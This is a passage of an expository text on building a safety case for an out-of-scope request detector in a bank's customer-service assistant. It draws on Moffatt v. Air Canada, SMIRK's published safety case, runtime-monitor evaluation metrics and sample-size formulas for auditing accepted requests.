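The £40 for a miss is invented, and few companies publish real figures. The best-documented case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy, on a page that the chatbot linked to, did not allow customers to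 apply after the trip.

Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for a refund within days. An employee admitted after months of emails that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree. Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It also found that customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another.

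The airline had to pay C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. This is roughly £480, the cost of twelve average misses in the example, and doesn't include staff time or bad publicity. Most customers who receive a wrong answer never file a claim, so the award is weak evidence of the average cost.

A detector might not have helped Moffatt. The chatbot covered bereavement fares, and the question was probably familiar. It identified the right subject but gave the wrong answer, so a check on the answer would have been more useful. The decision still shows that, at least in this tribunal, a company can't pass responsibility for a mistake to its software.

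Companies have also misjudged how many employees they could do without. In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot that sorts incoming calls, then reversed the decision in August (Information Age, *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*). The bank conceded that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*).

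The bank had said the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union disputed this and took a complaint to Australia's Fair Work Commission, as ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* reports. The bank then had to admit calls were rising. Managers had been using overtime and putting team leaders on the phones, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*.

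Even the claimed reduction in calls looks small compared with the cut of 45 jobs. At eight minutes a call, 2,000 fewer calls would save about 267 hours a week, the work of seven or eight full-time employees. Calls may take longer than that, and the bank may have had other reasons for choosing 45, but a team that was already busy could not have lost that many people without much longer waits.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began recruiting customer service staff again in 2025, after its chief executive acknowledged that it had gone too far in using a chatbot to cut costs. Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*, describes this case and a more recent one at Ford. In June 2026, Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers because its AI tools had performed worse than expected, but these engineers worked in quality control, not customer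 service.

ITPro presents the Australian bank as one of many companies abandoning such plans, but Bussewitz cautions that it is hard to know how common these reversals are, partly because companies do not always announce them.

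## What a safety case for the detector can claim

Before a bank puts a detector into service, somebody other than its developers should be able to check the reasons for trusting it. A safety case sets out those reasons. It divides one main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each.

The main claim has to be narrow enough to test. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots, recommends naming the model versions, the tasks, the operating conditions and the acceptable risk, as well as the changes that would call for new evidence. The bank's claim might read:

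"In the bank's app, with intent model 12, detector 4 and the threshold set on 1 November, fewer than 1 in 100 of the English messages that the assistant acts on will be out of scope, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the accounts it closes will be ones the customer did not want closed."

Six smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank has listed the hazards | Staff workshops, complaints, records of reopened accounts | Future harm will resemble past harm | A complaint about a harm that is not on the list |
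| The bank has defined the supported scope | Written conditions for each intent, which two reviewers apply to the same messages | The message and the customer's records contain enough to decide | Reviewers who often disagree |
| The detector catches enough | Tests on near requests, audits of accepted requests | Future requests will resemble the audited ones | An audit with too many misses, or a new product |
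| Employees resolve what it flags | A second check on a random sample of handovers | The second reviewer is right | Employees who close accounts for people with no authority over them |
| The queue copes | Waiting times on the busiest days, a rehearsed outage | Staff numbers hold up | Customers who give up before anyone answers |
| The bank monitors the system | Logs of every flag, action and model version, and planted test messages | Somebody reads the alerts | A planted fault that raises no alert |

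The list of hazards should include harm from false alarms. If the detector flags "My plastic's gone walkabout", a thief can keep using the card while the customer waits for an employee.

Evidence for one claim can easily be mistaken for evidence for another. The guarantee on false alarms from section 5 helps to show that the queue will stay manageable, but it doesn't support the claim about the catch rate. Customers' ratings of handovers on Taobao (section 6) are not evidence that employees took the right action. Average waiting times are weak evidence about the queue, because an outage can more than double the number of flags (section 7).

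The claims also depend on one another. If the detector catches 70% of out-of-scope requests and employees resolve 90% of those correctly, 63% reach the right outcome, assuming the two rates are unrelated. But during an outage, customers ask unfamiliar questions while employees rush, so both rates may fall together. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without checking for shared causes of failure.

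The safety case also needs evidence that monitoring works. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends that a monitor report each condition as established, violated or unknown, using "unknown" when evidence is missing or out of date. A month without alerts means little unless the bank has shown that a real problem would have triggered one. The bank can test this by sending the assistant made-up messages about dead relatives and checking whether the monitoring reports include those the detector misses.

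### SMIRK, a published safety case

SMIRK is an emergency-braking system for cars that exists only in a simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published its full safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) because researchers had no complete public example for a machine-learning component of this kind.

When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a detector checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to rebuild it. As with UDRIL (section 4), a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar input. When the error is large, SMIRK does not brake and leaves the decision to the driver.

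The project team identified two hazards. SMIRK could fail to detect a pedestrian, which is often fatal, although the driver can still brake. It could also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, and the driver can do almost nothing about that. The detector addresses only the second hazard.

The supported scope is limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the safety case contains 34 documents, data sets and other items. Engineers who had not developed the model ran the final tests on images that the developers had never used.

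| Final test | Limit | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |

SMIRK met the limit on false detections only with the detector, which rejected all the cubes and pyramids in the test. But the detector also rejected real pedestrians, and misses within 50 metres rose almost eighteenfold. SMIRK still passed because the limit on misses was generous enough to allow this increase.

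Over 90% of the additional misses, counted at all distances, were images of a man. The only man in the final test was a construction worker, and the training images showed men in casual and business clothes. Misses of the woman in the test rose only from 74 to 87. The testers nevertheless concluded that SMIRK had met all its requirements, including one to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance.

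In 25 simulated drives with a pedestrian in danger, SMIRK braked every time and avoided a collision in 23. In the other 13 drives, it never braked for a geometric shape.

Borg and colleagues report several limits to this evidence. The autoencoder was so unreliable at close range that SMIRK ignores it for objects less than 10 metres away. Developers had to add every object to the simulator, so the tests included few kinds of unfamiliar object. The safety case excludes deliberate attacks, and the researchers warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. Their industrial partners worried so much about liability that the project removed most of the record of who had contributed what. A bank could not do the same, because somebody has to be responsible for each claim.

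### What carries over to customers' messages

A bank can copy most of the method by listing the hazards of both missed detections and false alarms, setting limits before testing, using independent testers and keeping a log of known weaknesses. The construction worker example is a good reason to report results separately for groups of customers, such as those writing in a second language (section 5).

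*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) offers a way to find such groups. Its monitor sorts driving conditions into groups that people can understand, such as clear weather on a city street in daytime, and estimates each group's error rate, with a margin of error based on the number of examples. If the bank's intent model misclassifies 8% of 400 messages from second-language writers, the margin is about 2.7 percentage points either way.

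The tests for unfamiliar objects are much harder to copy. SMIRK's developers could list every shape that might appear on the road, but a bank cannot list everything customers might write. A cube also looks different from a pedestrian, while an unsupported request may look almost the same as a supported one. Whether a request is in scope may even depend on something outside the message. "Close my account" is in scope when the owner sends it, but not when a daughter sends it from her late mother's phone.

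A rejection also has a different effect. A driver using SMIRK is already watching the road and can brake at once, but a bank customer may have to wait for an employee.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

A catch rate alone is not enough, because a detector can prevent one kind of error and cause another, as SMIRK's did. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) defines three measures that cover both effects. Safety gain is the harm that a monitor prevents, residual hazard is the harm that remains, and availability cost is the useful work that the system stops doing because of the monitor.

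Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, use a simpler version for inputs that arrive one at a time:

safety gain = wrong answers flagged / all requests

residual hazard = wrong answers let through / all requests

availability cost = right answers flagged / all requests

The table applies these formulas to ten invented results.

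| Message | Intent model's answer | Right? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary requests, such as "what's my balance" | Various | Yes | No |
| "My plastic's gone walkabout" | Report a lost card | Yes | Yes |
| "Pls shut my acct thx" | Close an account | Yes | Yes |
| "Restart my newspaper delivery for monday" | Check a balance | No | Yes |
| "What is the cashback rate for my credit card" | Check a balance | No | Yes |
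| "My mother has died, what happens to her account?" | Close an account | No | No |

The safety gain is 2/10, the residual hazard 1/10 and the availability cost 2/10. The detector removed two thirds of the errors, but if an unwanted balance costs £8 and a mistaken closure £60, as in section 3, it prevented only £16 of the £76 of harm, or 21%.

Guerin and colleagues found similar gaps in their experiments. In one, a simulated pedestrian stepped out in front of a car, and a monitor could order an emergency stop. When the researchers counted errors in detecting pedestrians, the safety gain was 0.187 and the availability cost was 0.065. When they counted accidents instead, the monitor prevented half of them, but the availability cost was 0.800 because every stop ended the drive.

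In another experiment, a drone had to choose a place for an emergency landing. Rejecting a safe place could make the outcome worse because there might not be another, so the safety gain was sometimes negative. The flag on the missing card has the same problem. If the wait lets a thief spend £300, the bank should subtract that loss from the detector's safety gain as well as including it in the availability cost.

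### Three monitors on a runway

Dario and colleagues tested whether several kinds of monitor work better together. They trained a neural network to find the runway in images taken during landing, then added three checks:

- A scope monitor used the aircraft's position and angle to check that it was on a normal approach.
- A novelty monitor compared simple properties of the image, such as brightness, with those of the training images.
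- An error monitor compared the network's internal features with those from its correct answers in training.

Without monitors, the network was wrong on about a fifth of the 2,212 ordinary test images.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Scope | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Novelty | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Error | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
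| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

Together, the monitors rejected about half of the images that caused errors, but also 39% of the images the network had got right. The researchers conclude that the monitors complement one another, because their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. They also judge that systems with these monitors would reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

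The gain looks smaller when compared with random rejection. The three monitors rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting 41% at random would have given a safety gain of 0.082. Among the images they accepted, the network was wrong on 18%, down from 20%. Only the error monitor was clearly better than random rejection, with almost twice the gain. This supports the argument in section 3 for looking for likely errors, at least on ordinary inputs.

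The researchers then corrupted the images with fog, blur, noise and excess brightness. The scope monitor could not detect these changes, because the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so they tested only the other two monitors.

| Corruption | Wrong without monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild fog | 0.242 | 0.115 | 0.126 | 0.351 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.112 | 0.275 | 0.214 |
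| Mild noise | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.000 | 0.679 |
| Severe brightness | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.000 | 0.395 |

The monitors let no errors through under noise or severe brightness, but only because they rejected almost every image. The novelty monitor made nearly all of these rejections. Under medium frosted blur, the two monitors together caught less than a third of the errors. This blur apparently changed the four image properties too little to stand out, even though it nearly doubled the network's error rate.

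A bank should make the same comparison with chance. In the earlier example, its detector flags 6.3% of 10,000 requests and catches 70% of the out-of-scope ones, 11 times as many as it would by flagging the same number at random. If the intent model also misclassifies 8% of supported requests, the detector catches only 18% of all wrong answers, about three times as many as chance. Its safety gain is then 0.018, its residual hazard 0.081 and its availability cost 0.045.

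*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a further check, which discards a prediction when the features that the model normally relies on are absent. The paper notes that guidance from the European aviation regulator covers a model's internal picture of the situation as well as its input and output. A bank could try a similar check before closing an account. The message about the dead mother contains no request to close anything, so a check for such a request might stop the closure even if the message looks familiar.

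### Auditing the requests that the detector accepts

The bank can estimate its misses by having employees read a random sample of the requests the detector accepts (section 2). *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), which deals with a similar problem in search systems, shows that this takes fewer checks than sampling all the traffic. The reduction is small for a bank that flags only 6% of requests.

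If the employees find no misses among N requests, the 95% upper limit on the share of accepted requests that are misses is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

If 3,000 randomly drawn requests include no misses, the 95% upper limit on the true share of misses is just under 0.1%. If the true share were 0.1%, the chance of drawing 3,000 requests without a miss would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of requests gives nearly the same limit.

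The detector in the example accepts 9,370 requests a day, so 0.1% of those would be about nine misses. Since it catches 140 out-of-scope requests a day, its catch rate would be at least 94%.

A clean audit is unlikely at a catch rate of 70%, though, because the detector would miss 60 requests a day and a sample of 3,000 would contain about 19 of them. The upper limit would be about 0.93%, which means up to 87 misses a day and a catch rate of at least 62%. This would be just enough to support the first half of the bank's main claim, that fewer than 1 in 100 requests are out of scope. At 30 seconds per message, the audit would take 25 hours and cost £750 in wages.

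*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the same formula to false alerts in a detector of AI-written text and lists the conditions for using it. The bank has to choose the sample size before it sees any results. It can't stop early when the results look good, or keep drawing new samples until one has no failures. The requests also have to be independent, which rules out a sample of fifty messages copied from the same online template.

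The limit assumes that employees recognise every miss. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) allows for mistakes by adding the rate of labelling errors to the limit. If employees wrongly pass 0.1% of the messages they read, a clean audit of 3,000 supports a limit of 0.2% rather than 0.1%. Employees should therefore check the customer's records and later calls as well as the message.

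An overall limit is also a poor guide to rare, severe mistakes. If 2% of accepted requests are account closures, a sample of 3,000 contains about 60 of them. Finding no misses among those 60 only shows that the miss rate for closures is below 4.9%. The bank should audit closures separately, and at 200 a day it would need at least 15 days to collect 3,000. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 0.1% for all four intents at once, it needs 4,380 checks of each intent with no misses.

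### When to reopen the case

An audit applies only to the traffic the bank sampled from. If the bank starts selling mortgages, customers will ask the assistant about them the same day, and the old audit contains no such requests. In the terms of *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, the claim about the catch rate is then unknown until the bank audits the new traffic. In the meantime, a simple rule could send every message that mentions a mortgage to an employee.

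*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a way to track such changes. Developers attach a monitor to each assumption and give the monitor an identifier that links its log entries to the claim. A result can then strengthen, weaken or reopen the claim. At the bank, the product team's release calendar could be one of these monitors.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) recalculates a numerical confidence in each claim as operational data arrive. According to *CUBICS* (2026), most monitors report only whether a system has broken a rule, which makes it hard to know how much the risk has changed. Repeating the audit monthly would give the bank a number to compare over time.

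The safety case also needs review whenever the bank updates either model. Guérin and colleagues (section 3) point out that the best monitor for one model will probably not be the best for another, because the two models make different mistakes. If the detector uses the intent model's features, retraining the intent model changes the detector's scores, and the old threshold may no longer have the same effect. A detector with its own encoder would keep its scores, but it might accept requests that only the new intent model gets wrong. The bank could first release the new version to a tenth of its traffic, as IBM did (section 2), and collect 3,000 accepted requests in a little over three days.

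Deliberate evasion is harder to deal with because a fraudster can try different wordings until one gets through, then reuse it. Even if the average miss rate is 0.1%, the detector will miss that wording every time, and a random sample of past messages can't put an upper limit on the miss rate under deliberate evasion. The safety case should therefore rely on identity checks and payment limits against fraud, since neither depends on how a message is worded.

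### Whether the detector can carry weight in the argument

Researchers disagree about whether a safety case should give a detector any numerical credit. Kläs and colleagues recommend using detectors but consider it questionable to include them in the calculation, because familiar inputs alone cannot reveal the catch rate (section 5). They say the calculation should therefore assume that every out-of-scope input causes a failure. They describe the detector as a last line of defence that will catch at least some unforeseen problems.

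Borg and colleagues give their detector a larger role. In SMIRK's safety case, they use it to meet the requirement that the system reject objects unlike the training data, and their evidence is that it rejected the shapes in the test. Kläs and colleagues' objection applies here, because the developers chose those shapes themselves.

The bank's main claim depends on this choice. If 2% of requests are out of scope and the detector gets no credit, the bank has to assume that the assistant will act on all of them, which exceeds the limit of 1 in 100. If the bank uses the audit's upper bound of 0.93% instead, the claim holds.

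The audit answers part of the objection, because it gives the bank a representative sample of the out-of-scope requests that customers actually send. The bank can reasonably credit the detector for those requests as long as the traffic stays much the same. It has no evidence about kinds of request that have never appeared, so Kläs and colleagues' assumption is right for those.

They do give credit to simpler checks whose effect developers can estimate. Their example is a system that recognises German stop signs. If half of its out-of-scope cases occur outside Germany, and a location check identifies 99% of those, the check gets credit for 49.5% of all out-of-scope cases. A bank could check whether the logged-in customer owns the account the message is about. This check would flag a message that a daughter sends from her own login about her mother's account, however familiar the message looks.

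Irreversible actions need such safeguards. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* points out that periodic monitoring cannot protect an action that can't be undone and may go wrong between checks. A monthly audit would find the mistaken account closure weeks too late. The bank could ask the customer to confirm before it closes the account, or keep the account recoverable for 14 days. The paper also warns against assuming that stopping or asking for approval is always safe. For example, a customer whose card has been stolen needs it blocked immediately.

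Suppose that 40 of the 200 messages labelled as closures each day are out of scope, as in section 7. If a confirmation question stops 95% of the mistakes, two of the remaining 162 or so closures each day are unwanted, or 1.2%. This is far above the limit of 1 in 1,000 in the second half of the main claim. If employees also handle every closure and get 95% of the out-of-scope ones right, the figure falls to 0.1 a day, or about 0.06%, which meets the limit without relying on the detector.

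The lower figure assumes that the two checks fail independently. But both could fail for the same customer if a grieving daughter answers yes to whatever she is asked and an employee takes that yes as permission. If the checks mostly fail for the same customers, the true figure will be closer to 1.2%. To find out, the bank could call a random sample of people whose accounts it has closed.
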